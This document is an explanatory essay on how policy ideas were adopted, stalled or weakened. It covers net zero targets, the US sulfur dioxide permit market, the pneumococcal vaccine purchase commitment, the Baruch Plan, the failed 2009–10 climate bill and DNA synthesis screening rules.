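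The carbon removal in national net zero plans would need about 1.2 billion hectares of land, roughly the area of all the world's cropland, according to a study that Khosla cites. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, currently remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

The arithmetic of the carbon budget supports the critics. Suppose the world emits 42 billion tonnes a year and reaches net zero in 24 years, around 2050. It could get there in very different ways, and at 0.45°C per trillion tonnes the added warming would differ as well:

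| Path to zero | Total emitted | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| Halve emissions in six years, then cut steadily | 378 billion tonnes | 0.17°C |
| Cut steadily from the start | 504 billion tonnes | 0.23°C |
| No change for twelve years, then cut steadily | 756 billion tonnes | 0.34°C |
| No change until the last day | 1,008 billion tonnes | 0.45°C |

All four paths meet the target. The negotiators in Paris took the end point from the science but left out total emissions, which determine the temperature. India's environment secretary had made the same point.

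Others object on grounds of fairness. Article 4.1 ties the balance to equity and the eradication of poverty, but Khosla finds that most net zero pledges omit both and ignore past emissions. Some developing countries have called the pressure on every country to adopt a national target "anti-equity". Rich countries can also use the word "net" to shift the effort abroad. Norway, for example, aimed for carbon neutrality by 2030 but relied heavily on paying for cuts in other countries while it kept producing oil.

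The target's defenders accept much of this criticism and want to tighten the target. Richard Black, Steve Smith and Thomas Hale called it the most viable route to carrying out the Paris Agreement and urged people to "get net zero right — not get rid". Most proposals would narrow what counts as meeting it. Khosla wants countries with high past emissions to make their cuts early. Allen and colleagues want like-for-like balancing, in which anyone who burns coal or oil has to put the same amount of carbon back underground, because carbon stored in a forest can escape if the forest burns. Victor would keep the goal as a general direction and divide the work by sector, such as electric vehicles and offshore wind. This resembles Parson's advice to set up industry groups on the Montreal model.

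The defenders of net zero have the stronger argument on whether to keep the target, but the critics are right about what it lacks. Governments also delayed under concentration goals, percentage cuts and the 2°C limit, so it is hard to blame net zero for the delay. Net zero has made delay easier to see, because outsiders can now check whether each country has a date, a law and a plan. But a government that sets a target for 2050 will be long out of office by then, and nobody can show before 2050 that the target was missed.

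The obvious remedy is to restore the missing limit on total emissions. Britain did this before it had a net zero target, in a 2008 law that caps emissions over successive five-year periods. Few other countries have followed. The same problem arises among large companies. Of those with net zero targets, 78% now have a plan for reaching them, and 11% meet all seven of Net Zero Tracker's minimum tests of credibility.

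## Pollution permits and vaccine purchase commitments

Unlike most net zero pledges, the American program against acid rain set a fixed limit on total emissions. Congress adopted it in 1990 and let power plants meet the limit by buying and selling permits to pollute. Economists had proposed tradable permits in the 1960s, when almost nobody in politics wanted them. In 2004 two economists proposed that donors promise to pay for vaccines for poor countries before anyone had developed them, and within three years governments had pledged the money. Both ideas existed before politicians had a use for them, and turning them into policy meant settling details such as who would receive the permits and how many doses a company had to promise.

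### The idea in the 1960s

Thomas Crocker was a graduate student working on pollution when he proposed that a government cap the total amount of a pollutant and let companies trade permits to emit it, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Cap-and-Trade's Unlikely Critics*. He published the idea in 1966. Two years later John Dales, a University of Toronto economist who had studied pollution in the Great Lakes, explained in a short book how a government could set up such a market. Dales said the market would never appeal to either side in the quarrel between environmental groups and industry (Fialka, 2016, *The epic journey of a modest proposal*).

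For twenty years Dales was largely right. A few economists studied environmental policy seriously in the 1960s, but they had no part in making it, according to Schmalensee and Stavins, two economists who later assessed the acid rain program. Governments told companies what equipment to install, or set one emission rate for a whole class of plants, an approach that critics call "command and control". The EPA tried trading on a small scale. It let a power plant exceed the limit at one smokestack if the plant's total emissions fell, and in the 1980s it let oil refineries trade lead allowances while they phased lead out of gasoline. The lead trading saved about $250 million a year.

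### How a permit works

Suppose two power plants each emit 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 20,000 tons to 12,000. It gives each plant 6,000 permits, called allowances, each covering one ton of emissions. Plant A can cut its emissions for $100 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B needs equipment that would cut its emissions at a cost of $400 a ton.

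If the plants cannot trade, each has to cut 4,000 tons. If they can, plant A cuts 8,000 tons and sells its 4,000 spare allowances to plant B for, say, $250 each, so plant B does not have to cut anything.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of cuts with trading | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Payment for allowances | receives $1,000,000 | pays $1,000,000 | $0 |
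| Net result with trading | gains $200,000 | pays $1,000,000 | pay $800,000 |

Emissions are 12,000 tons either way, and each plant is $600,000 better off with trading. Any permit price between $100 and $400 would leave both plants better off. A regulator would have to know every plant's costs to order the cheapest set of cuts directly, but with trading the plants find those cuts themselves.

If the government had given plant A only 2,000 allowances and plant B 10,000, plant A would still have cut 8,000 tons and plant B nothing. The cuts would still have cost $800,000, but plant A would have paid for all of them. The division of allowances determines who pays but has almost no effect on the amount of pollution or the total cost of reducing it. Legislators were therefore able to give allowances to their own states in 1990 without weakening the program.

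### Acid rain and Project 88

In the 1970s American utilities built more than 400 tall smokestacks to meet limits on pollution near their plants. The stacks put sulfur dioxide high into the air, and it came down as acid rain or snow in the Northeast and Canada. In 1977 Congress required every new power plant, whatever coal it burned, to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from exhaust gas. This protected mines in the Midwest and Appalachia, whose coal was high in sulfur. If plants could choose how to cut emissions, many would buy low-sulfur coal from the West instead. Any new law to reduce acid rain would hurt one of these coal regions, and President Reagan opposed limits on acid rain. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 acid rain bills before 1989, and none passed.

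The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group, had hired economists when other environmental groups distrusted them. Its staff studied research on tradable permits, and in 1986 its president, Fred Krupp, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the environmental movement should work more with business. C. Boyden Gray, a lawyer in the Reagan White House, invited Krupp to lunch the day the essay appeared, and they stayed in touch.

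In May 1988 two senators, old school friends John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, decided to commission a report to push the presidential candidates to debate the environment. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman 2008) uses interviews and Heinz's archives to reconstruct what happened next. The senators raised $100,000 in a day. One funder was the Carnegie Corporation, which was also paying for the nuclear seminars. Robert Stavins, who had left EDF's staff to take a doctorate at Harvard, agreed in June to direct the project and had a draft ready for reviewers by August 10. The work went quickly because the contributors already knew their subjects. Tom Tietenberg, for example, who wrote the paper on acid rain, had published a book on emissions trading in 1985.

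The senators' aides then edited the economists' work. Heinz's aide sent Stavins seven pages of objections, including a demand to delete a tax on waste that Heinz had publicly opposed. Wirth's aide Russ Shay said economists care about net gains and losses, while "politicians are very focused on who wins and who loses". The draft came out in October, and the final version, Stavins's *Project 88* (1988), came out in December, after George H. W. Bush had won the election. It was originally meant to shape the campaign but had not done so.

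It is less clear how much the report shaped the law. McCauley and colleagues wrote their study in partnership with two Heinz family philanthropies and credit the senators generously. But Gray, who became Bush's White House counsel, already knew EDF's staff and, under Reagan, had got the government's budget office to study sulfur dioxide trading. In August 1988, five weeks before the draft came out, Bush promised to cut "millions of tons" of sulfur dioxide. Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade* traces the plan mainly to Krupp and Gray. The White House would probably have considered trading even without the report.

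Bush's aides are known to have used the report to persuade skeptics. Gray's deputy recalled taking a copy to each meeting with EPA officials, some of whom had already decided which equipment each Midwestern plant should install. Roger Porter, who led Bush's team on the bill, told doubtful Democrats that trading was a Project 88 idea, so they could support it without seeming to follow Bush.

### Turning the idea into a bill

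A consulting firm working for EPA estimated in March 1989 that cutting sulfur dioxide by 9 million tons would cost utilities $6 billion to $7 billion a year under ordinary regulation and $3.3 billion with even limited trading. The estimate gave the White House a reason to want trading, but the people drafting the bill did not yet agree on what trading meant.

The first White House wording did not cap total emissions. It limited the rate of emissions, and only at the dirtiest plants, so a plant that burned more coal could emit more. Nancy Kete, who managed EPA's acid rain work, realized that "we had been talking past each other for months". EDF refused to support a bill without a cap, because allowances have value only if they are scarce. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, said a cap would shut the economy down, but Bush accepted it.

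The size of the cut was based partly on analysis and partly on how the number would look. Officials estimated that the cost of cutting each additional ton would start to rise sharply at 7 to 8 million tons a year. Trading would raise that threshold, but nobody knew by how much. Bush chose 10 million tons, the most ambitious of three options, as Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*. It was a two-digit number, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980, and what environmental groups and Canada wanted.

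Brian McLean, a career official at EPA, made the program much easier to run. Under EPA's earlier schemes, officials often had to step in to manage permits and credits. In the spring of 1989 McLean proposed that EPA measure each plant's emissions continuously and check at the end of the year that the plant held enough allowances. The law added an automatic fine of $2,000 for each excess ton. One participant at a later workshop had at first opposed the costly monitors but came to think they were central to the program's legitimacy.

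### Allowances for votes

Most environmental groups disliked the plan. Members of the Clean Air Coalition debated a motion to censure EDF, and the chair of the Sierra Club called a right to pollute immoral. Heinz replied that companies had always had that right and that "now we're going to charge them for it."

Congress gave nearly all the allowances away. Selling them would have roughly doubled what the law cost the power companies, since they would have had to pay for their remaining emissions as well as for the cuts. Midwestern companies had the most to lose, and Chan and colleagues judge that free allowances were critical to getting those companies' consent, or at least their silence.

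Once lobbyists expected trading to pass, they turned to the allocation of allowances, which were worth about $2 billion a year. Congress wrote the formula into the law instead of leaving it to EPA. Plants that were already fairly clean got 20% more allowances than their actual emission rates would have earned them. Plants that installed scrubbers could draw on a bonus pool, which mainly helped six coal states. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois also got extra allowances.

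Joe Goffman, who had moved from EDF to the staff of the Senate's environment committee, saw that this generosity could push the total number of allowances over the cap. He helped insert a clause telling EPA to shrink everyone's allowances in proportion if that happened. The total did exceed the cap, by about 10%. Legislators could take credit for the allowances they had won for their states, and total pollution stayed within the limit.

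Robert Byrd of West Virginia tried to help coal miners more directly, with an amendment that would have given those who lost their jobs half pay for three years. It would have cost the Treasury about half a billion dollars. Bush threatened a veto, and the amendment narrowly failed. Allowances were also worth a great deal of money, but they did not appear in the federal budget.

Neither chamber voted separately on the allowances, so no one can count the votes they won. The whole bill passed 89 to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House, margins too wide for any single favor to have decided the outcome. The favors probably mattered more earlier, when a few coal-state senators could have stalled the bill as others had for a decade. Heinz's aide recalled that the trading plan itself split the coal-state senators. Byrd kept calling them together to look for ways to make the bill easier on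 coal, and the one that worked was the extra allowances for scrubbers. Bush signed the bill on November 15, 1990.

### Emissions and costs

Utility managers were wary of the new market. The first trade came in May 1992, after a broker, a friend of Gray's, asked the White House whether the government could order the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, to buy permits. The limits took effect in 1995 for the 263 dirtiest generating units and in 2000 for about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year.

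Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Almost all plants complied with the allowance program. Many cut emissions more than they had to in the first years, because they could save unused allowances for later. In 1990 EPA had expected the program to cost $6.1 billion a year. Two estimates from 1998 were $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion a year.

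Trading was only part of the reason costs were low. After railroads were deregulated, their rates for carrying low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993, and some plants would have switched coal without any law. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012), by Schmalensee and Stavins, attributes about a third of the early cuts in emissions to the railroads. It also reports that trading saved between 15% and 90% of what conventional rules would have cost. The estimates vary widely because each assumes a different alternative law. Savings are largest in comparison with a law requiring scrubbers everywhere, which would have prevented plants from using the cheap coal. Stavins had directed Project 88 and is not a neutral judge, but the paper covers the evidence against the program in some detail.

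The benefits also differed from those Congress had in mind. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected. More than 95% of the estimated benefit of $59 billion to $116 billion a year comes from people breathing fewer fine sulfate particles, and most of the evidence that these particles harm people accumulated after the law passed.

### How the market collapsed

The new evidence on health justified a much lower cap, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to lower it. President George W. Bush asked Congress to do so in 2002, but the bill died in committee. In 2005 EPA tried to cut emissions under its existing authority. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule would require plants in states whose pollution was harming their neighbors to hand over three allowances per ton instead of one. Companies could save old allowances for the new system, so the price rose in anticipation. Hurricanes and damaged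 rail lines pushed it higher.

North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The states pointed out that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop emissions that prevent another state from meeting air quality standards. Nationwide trading cannot guarantee this, because an upwind plant can buy allowances and keep emitting. In July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the rule, but it later let the rule stand while EPA wrote a new one. The new rule, issued in 2011, allowed trading only within states and, to a limited extent, within two groups of states.

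The 1996 price below comes from McCauley and colleagues, and the others from Schmalensee and Stavins.

| Date | Price per ton | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1996 | $65 | Plants had cut more than the law required |
| 2004 auction | $273 | Traders expected a tighter cap |
| 2005 peak | over $1,200 | EPA had issued its new rule, and low-sulfur coal was scarce |
| July 11, 2008 | from $315 to $115 in a day | The court struck down the rule |
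| 2012 auction | $0.56 | State limits had replaced national trading |

Pollution did not rebound when the market ended. Emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010, far below the cap, as companies prepared for the stricter rules. But the country lost a cheap way of making further cuts.

Chan and colleagues suggest that Congress fixed the cap because it distrusted EPA, and that this gave companies certainty. The Montreal Protocol's members had faced the same problem three years earlier and had given themselves a way to tighten limits without a new treaty. If the 1990 law had included a similar provision, EPA could have lowered the cap once the health evidence emerged, without stretching the meaning of another part of the act. Downwind states might still have sued over where the cuts took place.

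### A promise to buy vaccines

A company that develops a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor countries has a weak bargaining position. It must pay for research and build a factory before it can sell a dose. By then, governments and aid agencies know it cannot recover that money elsewhere and can press for a price that barely covers production. Companies foresee this and invest in something else. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*.

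In their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*, Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed a remedy called an *advance market commitment*. Donors promise to add a fixed amount to the price of any vaccine that meets a set standard, and in return the vaccine's maker agrees to sell it at close to the cost of production. The donors do not have to guess which laboratory will succeed, and they pay nothing if none does. The countries receiving the vaccine also pay a small share, so a vaccine that met the standard but that nobody wanted would earn nothing.

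Kremer and Glennerster had in mind diseases such as malaria, for which no good vaccine existed. In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, turned the idea into contract terms that donors could sign. The group recommended commitments for vaccines that were still far off as well as those that were nearly ready. In 2007 Britain, Italy, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a pilot. They chose a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

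### The payment formula

The simplest contract would pay a bonus for each dose until the fund ran out. Suppose the bonus is $3.50 and one company has the only vaccine. It could build a small factory making 30 million doses a year and collect the entire $1.5 billion over about fourteen years. A bigger factory would bring in the same total, only sooner, so the company would have little reason to build one.

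The pilot tied the money to output instead. Donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply X million doses a year for ten years would get this share of the fund:

share of the fund = (X ÷ 200) × $1.5 billion

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. The fund was divided in proportion to the doses promised, so each company earned 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, of it, which came to $225 million. The fund paid this as a bonus on the first doses sold, so the companies could recover the cost of their factories early. The price of each dose was capped at $3.50 throughout. Over ten years, a company would receive $1.05 billion from sales and $225 million from the fund, an average of $4.25 a dose.

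Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that by 2016 the program was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children, in 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2018 nearly half the children in those countries were getting the full course. India, by far the largest of them, started only in 2017, in just a few states. The price had fallen to $2.90, and in 2019 a cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India qualified. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives.

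### Paying for a vaccine that already existed

Critics of the pilot pointed out that it paid for something companies had already developed. A pneumococcal vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was on sale, and versions for the strains in poor countries were in late trials. The only new vaccine to appear during the program came from the Serum Institute, which also received substantial direct funding for research. Activists added that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make.

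Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the pilot, reply that when a vaccine is close to market, companies no longer need a reason to invent it but still need a reason to build enough factories to supply poor countries, and that the formula gave them one. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international agency, GAVI, bought for the same countries at around the same time without such a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized against pneumococcus.

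They argue that donors should err on the side of offering too high a price, and calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the companies would refuse $2. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed in the program at $2.90.

The comparison with rotavirus is suggestive, but it rests on one other vaccine, which the pilot's own designers selected. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of public reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, but add that the vaccine is so cost-effective, at about $83 per year of healthy life, that even a small chance of speeding it up would justify the program. This is a good argument for buying the vaccine, but it does not show that this contract worked better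 than an ordinary bulk purchase would have.

The reply answers the charge of waste but not the main criticism. The pilot is decent evidence that a purchase commitment can get factories built, but it provides little evidence on whether one can get a malaria vaccine developed. In a later paper, *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer, Levin and Snyder found that the best contract differs markedly depending on how far along the product is, so the pilot's formula might not suit a vaccine that is still far from being developed.

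### Why one idea waited longer

Tradable permits became law in 1990, 24 years after Crocker's article, and the limits took effect five years later. The vaccine commitment took three years to attract money and six to produce supply contracts. The difference probably has more to do with who stood to lose than with the quality of the ideas. Permits threatened existing regulations, whose defenders included EPA officials, environmental groups and the mines that scrubber requirements protected. The vaccine commitment imposed a cost only on donors, who had volunteered.

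Neither policy was prompted by new evidence about the problem. Politicians had known about acid rain for a decade and about childhood pneumonia for longer. Permits became attractive once a new president had promised to act and every familiar bill had failed. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, except that the permit proposal was still unfinished. Its cap, monitors and allocation formula were added between 1988 and 1990. In the vaccine case, the donors started with pneumococcus and left malaria for later because companies with a product in late trials had a reason to lobby, and politicians could expect results while still in office.

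Some of the concessions that won support did more harm than others. Free allowances were nearly harmless, because of the way permits work and because of Goffman's clause. The scrubber bonuses made the program slightly more expensive. The fixed cap reassured companies and a suspicious Congress, but it left the market unable to adapt and eventually destroyed it. The vaccine donors also changed the design, dividing the fund among several suppliers to encourage competition and secure the supply. Kremer and Glennerster had envisaged concentrating the reward on one company to make it large enough to justify research. The change did little harm for a vaccine that already existed, but it would weaken the incentive to be first to reach a distant target. Kremer and colleagues suggest that donors could launch several commitments together, so that a few quick successes keep politicians interested while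 companies work on the harder targets.

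## Ideas that stalled or arrived weakened

Every idea described so far, from warhead locks to vaccine commitments, had the backing of respected experts and a persistent advocate who took it to the people who could adopt it. The histories can't show that these advantages led to their adoption, because all of them end in some kind of policy, and the ideas that failed may have had the same advantages.

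Suppose, as an invented example, that someone tracked 100 policy ideas and that governments adopted 20 of them.

| Feature | Adopted ideas with it | Failed ideas with it | Adoption rate with it | Adoption rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respected expert backed the idea | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| A single office could adopt the idea | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 12 of 28 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

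Ideas with an expert behind them succeeded no more often than ideas without one, even though 18 of the 20 successes had an expert. Ideas with the second feature succeeded nearly four times as often as ideas without it, even though eight of the successes lacked it. Someone who read only the success stories would miss both facts and might tell advocates to recruit an expert first.

Nobody has the full list of failed ideas needed to fill in such a table with real data. Three well-documented cases are a poor substitute, but they show how far an idea can get before it stalls and how hard it is to agree afterward on why.

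### International control of atomic energy, 1946

Scientists were worrying about a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt, and urged both to open talks with the Soviet Union. Bohr left the second meeting believing he had made an impression, but the main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written for people who work on AI governance.

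The idea moved quickly after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan in March.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report started from the premise that inspections would not be enough. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and other bomb materials from the mine onward and do all the work that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run power plants, using "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities and bombs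 in stages, with the bombs last.

The consultants admitted that a skilled team could reverse the denaturing. Critics attacked them for relying on it, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The consultants also left open whether the United Nations would destroy the existing bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because Americans disagreed about the answer.

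President Truman then gave the job of presenting a plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and made four important changes:

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything.
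- Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining that the report had assigned to the international authority.

Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946, telling the UN's new atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) quotes him. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Moscow, so the idea stopped at adoption, after it had become the official policy of the only country with the bomb.

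One explanation is that Baruch was to blame. Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to show both first. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

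A second explanation is that no plan would have worked, because Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. A third is that any two rivals would have faced a dilemma over monitoring. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the locations of the Soviet plants to the American air force.

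The Americans were not wholehearted either. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Historians disagree about Baruch's own motives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt", while one historian Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy.

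Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have saved the plan. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have helped, and that success would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two equally strong powers. This seems right, although the evidence on the Soviet side is thin and nobody formally tested the milder Acheson–Lilienthal version. That version also had the United States give up its bombs last, so Baruch worsened a feature Moscow already had reason to dislike.

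If the plan had several causes of failure, each enough to sink it, then its failure is weak evidence about any one of them. It does not show that Baruch's ego sank the plan, or that shrewder scientists would have rescued it. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this, warn that the episode is only one observation, and advise readers to study the moments along the way more than the outcome. One such moment came within a year of Hiroshima, when a plan to give up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made became official policy. Meanwhile, secrecy kept the government from understanding its own position. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven. The scientists who most wanted international control spent much of that year lobbying over a domestic law on who should run the American atomic program.

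According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. A much weaker version of the plan arrived in 1957, when governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own the world's uranium. Oppenheimer's group had rejected inspection alone as inadequate. Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

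### The American climate bill of 2009–10

On June 26, 2009, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill that would cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, the method Congress had used against acid rain. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on the bill because no similar bill could get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

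*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives the best-known explanation. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health insurance reform, which succeeded in the same Congress under the same president. The health reformers had prepared by studying their defeat of 1993–94, while the climate reformers had studied a victory, the acid rain law of 1990, and planned to repeat its bipartisan bargain. The climate reformers' preparation is an example of selection on success, though Skocpol allows that neither approach looked irrational beforehand.

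The two campaigns also built different organizations. The main new one for climate was the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that negotiated a detailed blueprint for the bill. Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to the talks. Skocpol argues that the bargaining was lopsided because a company could help write the bill while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it, but the environmental groups had no other plan and kept giving ground. Health reformers built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and local groups that could pressure members of Congress in their own districts.

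The climate campaign relied on advertising to reach the public. One effort spent about $50 million on mass advertising during the Senate debate, using the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". In a national poll in May 2009, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and told families that it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. When the bill was in trouble in 2010, senators faced little pressure from outside Washington to pass it.

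Eric Pooley replied to Skocpol in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. Pooley had written a book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups Skocpol criticized. Pooley argued that the coalition with business was the most effective part of the campaign, since it broke corporate America's effective veto and got the bill through the House. The campaigners had also sought out unions, veterans and faith groups, but those alliances were weak. The 2008 election had created only a brief opportunity, so they had no time to build a popular movement first. "The real problem was execution, not strategy," Pooley wrote, while agreeing that they had no plan for the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that emerged that summer.

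The argument about time helps Pooley less than it seems to. Health reformers faced the same election and the same policy window, and they had started organizing years before the window opened, as advocates should on Kingdon's account.

Other replies blamed factors outside the campaign. Michael Levi argued in *Why Green Jobs Couldn't Sell The Climate Bill* that in a recession, voters with jobs care about keeping them and have little interest in the new ones a bill might create. Skocpol answers that health reform, also huge and unpopular with powerful industries, passed during the same recession. David Roberts of Grist blamed the Senate's 60-vote requirement, since environmentalists had majorities in both chambers and would have won in most other democracies.

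Mother Jones' *Obama and Climate Change* (2010) estimated that even a diluted climate bill never had more than about 55 votes, a majority but short of the 60 needed in the Senate. But in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol pointed out that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out the special procedure that would have let a climate bill pass with 51. Any count of 55 supporters must have included many of them. Some senators were apparently willing to support the bill because they knew it would not pass, so the 60-vote rule may have made support for the bill look stronger than it was.

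Party polarization also weakens the comparison with health reform. In the House, 44 Democrats voted against the climate bill, many from places that depended on coal or oil, and it passed only because eight Republicans supported it. Similar Democrats in the Senate were always going to refuse, so the bill needed Republicans there too. Health reform passed the Senate without any Republican votes on Christmas Eve 2009, with 58 Democrats and two independents in favor, a few weeks before a special election in Massachusetts cost the party its sixtieth seat. By then, Republican senators who had once sponsored carbon limits, including John McCain, were backing away. According to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013), Skocpol found that Republicans in Congress were significantly more hostile to climate regulation than Republican voters were.

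The explosion of a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 probably hurt the bill, though it should have helped. Democrats cited the spill as proof that the country needed cleaner energy (Columbia University's Earth Institute, *The Policy Buffet, Part 5*, 2010). But the Senate compromise relied on concessions to oil-state senators, and the spill made those harder to offer. A focusing event can draw attention to a problem while undermining the compromise meant to solve it.

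The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying contributed to the bill's failure. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Using those records and a forecast of how the bill would affect each company's profits, Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying by publicly listed firms cut its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, as Meng explains in *Learning from past climate policy failures*. The estimate depends on their model, but the other explanations for the bill's failure come with no estimate at all.

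Skocpol is persuasive about what the campaign lacked, but less so about whether a popular base would have changed the result, and some of her own evidence suggests it would not have. The Washington insiders she and a colleague interviewed about health reform dismissed the grassroots network's role, though she still credits it. She also calls the climate bill's defeat "quite unsurprising", given the Senate's rules and the Democrats' regional divisions. A network like the health reformers' might have held some wavering Democrats, but it is hard to see how it would have secured the Republican votes that disappeared.

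### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order a genetic sequence from a company and receive the DNA by mail. To screen an order, the company compares it with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins and checks who the customer is before deciding whether to fill it. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that suppliers do this routinely. A 2007 report that the bioengineer Drew Endy co-wrote included screening among several options for governing the technology.

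The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, and it was voluntary. Companies turned it into an industry standard, which they updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). HHS published a draft revision of its guidance in April 2022 and collected comments for 60 days. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), came out in October 2023 and was still voluntary.

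| Date | Federal step | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Guidance for suppliers | Nobody |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance | Nobody |
| April 2024 | White House framework | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, starting in April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Order to revise or replace the framework | Unclear |
| November 2026 | New national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, in phases until October 2027 |

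Concern about AI moved nucleic acid synthesis screening forward. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to act, and OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Scientists had proposed screening about twenty years earlier for other reasons, so the solution existed before the problem that advanced it, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

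The framework rested on an order that could be reversed. Parts of it were due to take effect on April 26, 2025, and on May 5 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. Legis1 (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the White House had done so. Companies meanwhile faced a stricter standard on October 13, which would require them to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if those sequences do not resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance had not appeared less than two weeks before that date.

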